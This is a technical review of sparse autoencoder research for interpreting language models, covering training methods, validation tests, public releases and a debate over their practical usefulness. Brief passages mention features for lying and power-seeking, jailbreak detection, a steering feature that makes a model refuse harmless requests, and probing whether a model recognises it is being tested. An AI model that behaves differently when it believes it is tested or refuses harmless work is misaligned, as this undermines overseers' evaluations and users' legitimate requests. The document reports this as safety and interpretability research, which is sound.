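Because recovery on synthetic data was low, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether the usual scores on language models would reveal such a failure. Unlike the studies of shuffled and random hosts, it leaves the host model unchanged and randomizes part of the SAE. In one baseline, the dictionary directions are random and fixed while the encoder learns. In another, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third,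 the encoder vectors are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160. "Classification" is how accurately the single best feature identifies a property such as the topic of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether swapping feature activations can change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French.

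| SAE | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model used a description of each feature to predict which texts activate it. Its accuracy was 90% for the trained SAE and 88% for the SAE with nearly fixed directions.

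The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it compares the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAEs on all three scores. Across layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. However, the gaps are often small, which is the more important result. With tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any property by chance, so a decent classification score is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

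"Random" is also too strong a word for the most successful baseline. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still point partly toward something new:

d = 0.8 · (random start) + 0.6 · (learned part)

In a space of 2,304 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so d can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true direction. Training can also make its encoder vector an accurate detector. The paper proves that an arbitrary true direction almost certainly lies outside the range of these directions, but a partial match with a good detector may be enough for these scores. The fixed encoder is the stricter control, because training can't change which texts each feature responds to. It did worse, though about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 in the description test.

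### A toy network and a test of cause and effect

A network that learns its own feature directions is more like a language model than data built from random directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network that compresses 32 variables into 8 numbers and then reconstructs them, using the design from Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models of superposition. Each variable is active 5% of the time, and errors on later variables count for less. The trained network dropped the ten least important variables and represented the other 22, whose true directions are columns of its weight matrix.

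Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 numbers. A TopK SAE with four active features recovered all 22 directions in each of three runs, using a threshold of 0.9 on a score that ignores sign. An SAE with an L1 penalty and a similar L0 recovered 77%. With 13 active features, the TopK SAE's reconstruction error was about 34 times lower than with four, but it recovered only 11% of the directions. On average fewer than two variables are active, so an SAE with 13 active features can reconstruct each vector by combining many wrong directions.

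Bal also used these SAEs to test directly for shrinkage, keeping the same active features in each SAE and recalculating only their strengths to minimise the error. For the L1 SAE, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. For TopK, which has no penalty on strength, the average strength hardly changed.

An SAE feature's direction can match a variable well even if the feature has no effect when that variable is present. To test for an effect, Bal activated one variable at a time, set the matching SAE feature to zero and ran the rest of the network. In the SAE with four active features, the output for that variable typically changed about 169 times as much as the other outputs. In the SAE with 13 active features, the typical effect was zero, because in 17 of 22 cases the matching feature was never active when its variable was.

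The paper's abstract describes these 17 cases, or 77%, as features that had passed the recovery bar, but the detailed results identify only one that did. In a second run with more reproducible software settings, the SAE with 13 active features recovered 18 directions, of which 3 belonged to features that were never active for their variable. In the better SAE this happened for 2 of 22. These rates are unreliable estimates because the number of recovered directions changed so much between runs.

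The explanation of the two cases in the better SAE is better supported. The network represented variables 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998, which is an efficient way for two variables that are rarely active together to share one dimension. One SAE feature lies along this line and responds to variable 1 on every test input, but it never responds to variable 8 because that would require a negative activation. A score that ignores the sign still counts variable 8 as recovered, with a similarity of 0.9997. When Bal forced the SAE feature to a negative value, the output for variable 8 rose strongly, so the direction can be used to steer the network even though it can't be used to detect variable 8.

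Much of this gap between recovery and causal effect would disappear if the score kept the sign. Bal also tested only the closest match for each variable, so another SAE feature with a slightly lower similarity may respond to variable 8. But some failures don't depend on the sign. One feature had a similarity of 0.92 with its variable, but TopK never selected it because other features always had larger activations. Checking whether a matched feature is ever active takes little compute and would catch both kinds of failure.

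The network has no words, context or attention, and its variables are independent. Opposite pairs are a natural solution in 8 dimensions, but nobody has shown that they are common in language models. Bal's check on GPT-2 small used 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those matches was with a feature that was never active.

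### A transformer built to be sparse

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, wanted known directions in a model that processes real text. They trained a transformer on TinyStories whose MLPs work like TopK SAEs:

y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · r))

Here r is the MLP's input and y its output. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight may be active on a token. Each active neuron adds its column of V_out, called its value vector, multiplied by its activation. Therefore y is an exact weighted sum of eight known vectors, and anyone can read all 8,192 from the weights.

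These vectors are the true parts of the computation by construction, but whether the neurons mean anything must be tested separately, because even neurons that are active one at a time can be polysemantic. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which texts activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss and 67% for those in one of the same width. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, as in "learned a lesson", and another responds to loud noises.

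The researchers used the third of the five MLPs to compare an SAE with a transcoder, which has the same structure but predicts the MLP's output from its input. Without the constant terms, the two compute

SAE: y ≈ W_d · TopK(W_e · y)

transcoder: y ≈ W_out · TopK(W_in · r)

The SAE's task is easier in one respect, because it receives the vector it must reproduce, while the transcoder has to learn what the MLP does. Both had 8,192 features, eight of them active.

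The transcoder's error was 0.010, 3.8 times lower than the SAE's 0.038. The mean max cosine similarity between the true value vectors and the learned directions was 0.709 for the transcoder, 52.6% higher than the SAE's 0.465. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24 if the value vectors were spread evenly through the space. The SAE had therefore learned something about the true vectors, but its typical match was poor, even though the correct dictionary was available to it and its error was under 4%.

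Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the transcoder's stricter task. An SAE can use any directions that add up to the right output, while a transcoder must also respond to the inputs that make each neuron active. But the comparison favors the transcoder, because it has the same form as the MLP it imitates and could in principle copy it exactly. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 4 or 16 active features and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, so that the forms no longer matched. In every case, the transcoder's similarity was still at least about 1.5 times the SAE's. These versions are still much closer to the sparse MLP than to an ordinary one, so the advantage could be smaller on a host such as model A.

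The known neurons also let the researchers watch superposition arise. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Most of the activity associated with a sparse neuron was spread over about 20 ordinary neurons, and most of an ordinary neuron's activity came from about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined features for words for parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The origin of its polysemanticity is known, which is never the case in a normally trained model. However, the ordinary MLP only learned to copy outputs, and a network that learns to predict text from the start might combine its features differently.

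The model has only 256 dimensions and was trained on simple children's stories, so it has few of the abstract features that researchers look for in larger models. It also has exactly eight active neurons on every token, whereas the number of features an ordinary MLP uses is not fixed.

### Formal languages and arithmetic

When a model is trained on a task with strict rules, researchers know which variables it must track, but not which directions it uses to represent them. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a small fragment of English grammar. The transformers have two blocks and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and more than 99% of the strings they generate obey the rules. The SAEs reconstruct the output of the first block.

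In the arithmetic language, the operator comes first, so "+ 3" needs one more expression to be complete and "+ ×" needs three. A model has to count how many expressions are missing. The TopK SAEs learned a feature that is active exactly when one expression is missing. Other SAEs learned features for deeply nested brackets and for each part of speech in the English fragment.

SAEs with an L1 penalty did not yield interpretable features, and small changes to the set-up had large effects. Menon and colleagues replaced the first block's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the model still produced valid strings. On the English fragment, it did so an average of 92% of the time with TopK SAEs and 0.3% with L1 SAEs. When they rescaled both the inputs and the reconstructions to a standard size, the TopK average fell to 0.4%.

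The interpretable features also failed the causal test. The researchers fixed the counting feature at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum, and let the model complete expressions with four, one, two or eight parts missing. The model added the correct number every time. Fixing the adjective feature did not change how many adjectives the other model produced. These results show that a perfect match with a known variable is not enough to establish that a feature affects the output. The counting feature may still be meaningful, because the second block may read the same information from other features. Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training loss to favor features that affect the output, and report early success.

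*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used the same English grammar with two-layer transformers. All but one of the SAE types tested had features that were active together across different parts of speech. The parts of speech also occupied different numbers of dimensions, so no single k in a TopK SAE suited them all. Languages generated by such grammars have few variables and tiny vocabularies, so they lack the rare, specific features that make up most of an SAE's dictionary for natural text.

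The best-understood one-layer transformer performs modular addition, in which 5 + 4 gives 2 if the modulus is 7. According to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), it represents the input numbers a and b as angles. The MLP computes the cosine and sine of a + b at five frequencies, and the unembedding reads them through about ten directions. Replacing parts of the network with these formulas did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it.

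The study did not use an SAE, but the known solution suggests that one would have trouble recovering the ten variables. Nearly all of them are nonzero on every input and about half are negative, whereas an SAE is designed to find features that are rarely active and never negative. It would probably cover each circle of angles with several features that are active over different ranges. Those features could reconstruct the activations well and have clear meanings, but none would be a variable in the algorithm.

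## What carried over to larger models

In 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on the large models that people use. The basic result has since held in much deeper models, where SAEs also find interpretable features that affect the output. Newer methods have largely replaced the L1 penalty and the resampling of dead features used in the one-layer recipe. Logit weights capture almost all of a feature's effect in a one-layer model, but only part of it in a deeper one.

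### The first deeper hosts

Evidence from deeper models appeared at about the same time as the one-layer study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their SAEs had a ReLU and an L1 penalty, like Anthropic's, but they tied the encoder weights to the decoder weights and trained on only 5 to 50 million activation vectors. Each training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

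A feature's score measured how well GPT-3.5 could predict its activations on other text from an explanation written by GPT-4. SAE features scored well above random directions, individual dimensions of the residual stream, and the directions of greatest variance found by principal component analysis (PCA). Their lead shrank with depth, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The scoring method may partly explain this, because GPT-4's explanations were based only on the text that activates a feature, and features near the output are often easier to explain by the tokens they promote.

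The features also affected the model's behavior. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied the activations of selected features from one run to the other. They needed fewer SAE features than PCA directions to move the prediction a given distance toward "Vanessa".

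Reconstruction was poor by later standards. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 25 to 40. The typical probability the model assigned to the correct token therefore fell by more than a third.

The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many features never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons and too few to undo superposition. Separate encoder and decoder weights kept more features alive, which supports Anthropic's choice not to tie them. In the early MLP layers, however, a large share of features were alive. The only MLP in a one-layer transformer is also the first, so Bricken and colleagues may have studied an unusually easy layer. They also used far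 more data and restarted dead features, so depth is only one possible reason for the difference.

### A production model

Anthropic then moved from a research model to a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, whose exact size it has not disclosed. They kept the linear encoder with a ReLU, the linear decoder and the L1 penalty, but adopted the April 2024 recipe's changes to scaling and to the penalty.

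The main change was where they attached the SAE. Instead of MLP activations, it reconstructed the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than the MLP, which saves compute, and the team expected the middle layer to contain abstract features. They trained three dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
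| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

In each case, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

The low rate of dead features that Anthropic reported for its April recipe, under 1%, did not carry over to the larger dictionaries. Some of the increase may be due to how Templeton and colleagues defined a dead feature, which was one that was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of being inactive throughout such a sample, and larger dictionaries tend to contain rarer features.

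One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Many features respond to the same idea in several languages. The likelihood score that Bricken and colleagues used for Arabic script can't test such features, because no fixed set of tokens defines a concept like "tourist attraction". Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activating passages per feature on how well they fitted the proposed interpretation.

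For the four features they tested this way, the strongest activations all fitted the proposed interpretations well. As in model A, specificity fell at weaker activations, where the bridge feature also responded to similar bridges and other monuments. The team had chosen these four because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings aren't representative of features in general. The researchers also found features for lying and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying.

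### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE is one of the few methods tested directly on both one-layer and larger models. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) to remove shrinkage, the L1 penalty's tendency to make active features too weak.

Consider one feature whose true strength is a single number x. With a summed squared error, training minimises

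(x − f)² + λf

The loss, (x − f)² + λf, is smallest at f = x − λ/2. For x = 1 and λ = 0.2, that is f = 0.9, where the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The correct answer, f = 1, has a loss of 0.20, so training settles on a strength that is too low.

A standard encoder uses one number both to decide whether a feature is active and to estimate its strength. Only the first decision needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE therefore separates the two:

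1. The gate computes a weighted sum of the input, π, for each feature. The feature is on if π is positive and off otherwise.
2. The magnitude path uses the same weights, multiplied by a learned factor for each feature, with a bias of its own. A ReLU turns the result into a strength.
3. The feature's activation is this strength if the gate is on and zero if it is off.

An on-off step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train the gate through it. The loss therefore has two additional terms that act on π directly. With x now standing for the whole activation vector again, it is

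loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term trains the actual reconstruction. The second penalises only the gate. The third trains the positive values of π to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder, x̂_gate, which pushes the gate to turn on. Because that copy is frozen, the penalised values can't distort the dictionary's directions.

In the example with x = 1, the second and third terms give π = 0.9. This is too small, but it is positive, so the gate is on. The strength f appears only in the first term, (1 − f)², which is smallest at f = 1. For a weak feature with x = 0.05, the same formula gives π = −0.05, so the gate stays off. The penalty now sets a threshold of 0.1 without reducing the strength of features above it.

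Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on the MLP activations of GELU-1L, for a close comparison with Anthropic's work. They also tested them on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much compute as training a standard SAE, so the standard SAEs in the comparison had 50% more features.

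On GELU-1L, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than standard SAEs at the same L0. Their reconstructions had no systematic error in length, while those of the standard SAEs were too short, especially under a strong penalty. Gated SAEs also recovered more of the loss at every site in both larger models, where they often needed half as many active features for the same score. On Pythia-2.8B, their reconstructions again showed no shrinkage.

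The only evidence on interpretability comes from the larger models. Raters scored 150 features from Pythia and 192 from Gemma as 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable), without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasonably concluded that the two types were similarly interpretable.

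"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" used the one-layer model to find out why the method works. It froze the directions of a trained standard SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement, so most of the gain must come from better encoder and decoder directions. In Bal's toy network, by contrast, recalculating the strengths removed 91% of the error. Bal's correction was more powerful because it could choose a new strength for every input, and most of the directions there were already right.

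### Sparsity without an L1 penalty

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, applied TopK SAEs to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. These SAEs keep only the k largest activations on each token, so they need no L1 penalty. Researchers set L0 directly through k instead of training several SAEs to find the λ that gives the L0 they want. Without a penalty that shrinks activations, a single feature with x = 1 gets f = 1.

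JumpReLU SAEs, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each feature a learned threshold instead and leave values above it unchanged. A Gated SAE with shared weights computes the same function, so the main difference lies in training. The following invented values show how TopK and JumpReLU differ:

| | Encoder sums | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.2 |
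|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK and JumpReLU both have an average L0 of 2 here. TopK must drop a fairly strong feature on the first token and keep a weak one on the second, while JumpReLU can use three features on the first token and one on the second.

JumpReLU training penalises the number of active features. For one feature with true strength x and activation f, the loss is λ if f = x and x² if f = 0, so the feature should be active only if x is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.2, that threshold is about 0.45, and above it the activation equals the true strength.

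Bricken and colleagues had avoided this penalty because the count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. But the average count over many tokens changes smoothly as a threshold moves, at a rate that depends on how many encoder sums lie close to the threshold. JumpReLU training estimates this rate from the sums within a narrow band around the threshold and uses it as a substitute gradient. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity than Gated and TopK SAEs.

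### Dead features without resampling

Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent dead features, since a feature that never ranks among the k largest still gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues added a second loss term, AuxK. At each step, it selects the dead features with the largest encoder sums and trains them to predict the live features' reconstruction error, x − x̂, through the same decoder. This moves dead features toward what the dictionary lacks, as resampling was meant to do, but without sudden restarts. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, almost no features were dead at the end of training.

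Ghost grads, Anthropic's earlier method, work on a similar principle but had done worse than resampling at Google DeepMind. In the notes that open with Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Rajamanoharan traced part of the problem to the method making larger updates to each dead feature when fewer features were dead. When he multiplied the extra loss by the share of features that were dead, ghost grads performed about as well as resampling on models from GELU-1L to Pythia-2.8B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso weaken AuxK in the same way when few features are dead.

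Gao and colleagues also replaced resampling in the standard ReLU SAEs they trained on GPT-4 for comparison. They used Anthropic's method of gradually increasing the L1 penalty over the first 5% of training, and these SAEs had few dead features. The April recipe isn't always enough to prevent dead features, however, as Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary shows.

In the same Google DeepMind notes, Lewis Smith discarded the encoders of several trained SAEs and used a search algorithm to choose features from their dictionaries. On a one-layer model, the dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best reconstructions, even when he allowed far fewer than 99 active features. He found similar results in larger models. The best L0 for learning feature directions may therefore be higher than the best L0 for using them.

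### Effects that pass through later layers

In model A, the logit weights differ from a feature's real effect only because of the final layer norm and the softmax. In a deep model, they measure only the feature's direct path to the output, which is one of many. Suppose that a feature in a middle layer directly adds 2 to the logit of "sea". It also activates a later feature at strength 1.5, and that feature's logit weight for "sea" is −1. The total effect is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, a quarter of the first feature's logit weight. Later attention blocks can also carry the effect to other positions, which is impossible for an MLP feature in a one-layer transformer.

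Interpreting a feature by the tokens it promotes still works in the last layer of a deep model. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in the last layer of a six-layer model that responds to text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis. To find out what activates this feature, they removed features in the previous layer one at a time and measured how much its activation fell. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of the features that cause it to activate.

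Logit weights can also be informative in earlier layers. Conmy and Nanda found a feature in the residual stream before layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, whose activating text and logit weights both pointed to anger. They tested it by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes, and compared it with an earlier steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm". The feature alone produced angry text with less damage to the model's predictions than the vector caused. In a similar test with weddings, the features they picked by hand as interpretable steered worse than the original wedding vector. Because steering measures the combined effect of all later paths through the model, it doesn't show which of them matter.

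Loss recovered also becomes less useful in deeper models, as the GPT-2 XL figures showed. Rajamanoharan therefore reported the increase in the host model's loss for deep models, and several later studies do the same.

### Crosscoders and circuit tracing

A deep model may also build up one variable over several layers. For example, the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 might each add a third of the direction that marks a plural subject. An SAE on any one of their outputs would receive only a weak version of it, a problem that Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 5 would receive the whole direction, which is one reason they chose the stream. But separate SAEs on the stream after each layer would learn the same variable repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues had already noticed features in different layers with similar meanings and directions.

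Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced later in 2024, treat the repeated features as one. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers together. With xˡ for the activations at layer l,

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_eˡ xˡ + b_e)

x̂ˡ = W_dˡ f + b_dˡ

Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each layer. This removes the duplicates, but it hides the order of events, because a feature's activation can depend on layers after the one where it has its effect.

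For circuit tracing, which follows the steps that lead to one particular output, Anthropic therefore used cross-layer transcoders in 2025. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

ŷˡ = Σ W_d^(l′→l) f^(l′), summed over all layers l′ up to l

A plural-subject feature could thus begin in layer 3 and account for the contributions in layers 4 and 5 too. The method then works as follows:

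1. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention weights, its layer-norm scales and the transcoder's errors.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, holding the recorded values fixed and adding the errors back so that the output stays the same.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the input of every later feature and to the logits.
4. Remove weak links, and test the remaining ones by changing features in the original model.

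With attention and layer norm fixed, a feature that is twice as active contributes twice as much to whatever it feeds. This restores the linearity that made the one-layer transformer easy to study. In the graph, the links from features to output tokens extend the one-layer model's logit weights to several layers, and the links between features cover the indirect routes. The error terms represent whatever the transcoder failed to capture. But the graph holds for only one prompt, and it doesn't show why the attention weights took their recorded values.

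The method also needs large dictionaries, because it has a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers. A model with 30 layers needs 465 of these matrices, where ordinary transcoders would need 30. Another difficulty is deciding how many features each layer may use. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the K highest, so some layers can use more than others. It adapts AuxK in the same way to revive dead features.

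### Current SAE releases

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, and many researchers rely on published collections. A comparison by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, together with the list of models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), gives this picture:

| Collection | Hosts | What the SAEs reconstruct | Features per SAE | Type |
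|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 32K, 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | same | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | same | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | chat versions of Qwen3 | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU |

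None of the five uses the ReLU and L1 penalty of 2023 or reconstructs MLP activations, which the original one-layer work used. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries have 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions for most of the models it covers. Anthropic's largest dictionary for model A had 256 times as many features as neurons, and the team was still finding new features. The open dictionaries are therefore unlikely to cover everything their much larger models represent.

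Larger models also need preparation steps that the 2023 recipe didn't include. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the two Gemma Scope collections and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens, and Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activation vectors without stating the cutoff.

He and colleagues, who made the Qwen3-Instruct collection, tried to use a feature to make the models refuse every request, harmful or harmless. In Qwen3-4B, adding the feature's direction raised the refusal rate in one test set from 69% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. The feature clearly affects refusal, but steering with it would be a poor safeguard because the model also refuses many harmless requests.

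### The dispute over practical usefulness

In early 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. A year later, it reported that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with a task that people care about for other reasons. They chose to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

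The researchers compared classifiers that used SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the residual stream. They trained the classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

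Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also report that simple methods match SAEs in tasks such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same group, suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. In results from Ghosh and colleagues, for example, training one BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B on 500 million vectors instead of 5 million raised loss recovered from 98.4% to 98.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the best single feature in classification tasks from 70% to 67% and made absorption more common.

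Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not make a better classifier. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a different question. He also thought that the success of a simple method outside interpretability counts against the need for interpretability in general, not against SAEs in particular. He would rather test SAEs on tasks where a person can recognise an unwanted concept, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and remove it without labelled examples. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

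Marks's first objection is convincing for the classifiers limited to a few features, but it does not explain another result. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features, and these still did significantly worse on new prompts than probes on the original activations. The SAE had lost information that the task needed. In its reply to Marks, the team also stressed that the probing experiment was only part of the case for its decision, which rested on several failed applications and on known faults such as absorption.

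Despite their disagreement, both sides see SAEs as useful for exploring a model and forming hypotheses, and neither treats the features as a complete list of what the model represents. Smith and colleagues themselves used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, so a classifier could have told them apart without detecting harm.

Laboratories have continued to train SAEs on their own models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen team presents Qwen-Scope as a set of tools for model development. There is less public evidence that laboratories use SAEs to check new models before release. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one such use, in which researchers examined SAE features to learn how the model represents the possibility that a conversation is a test.
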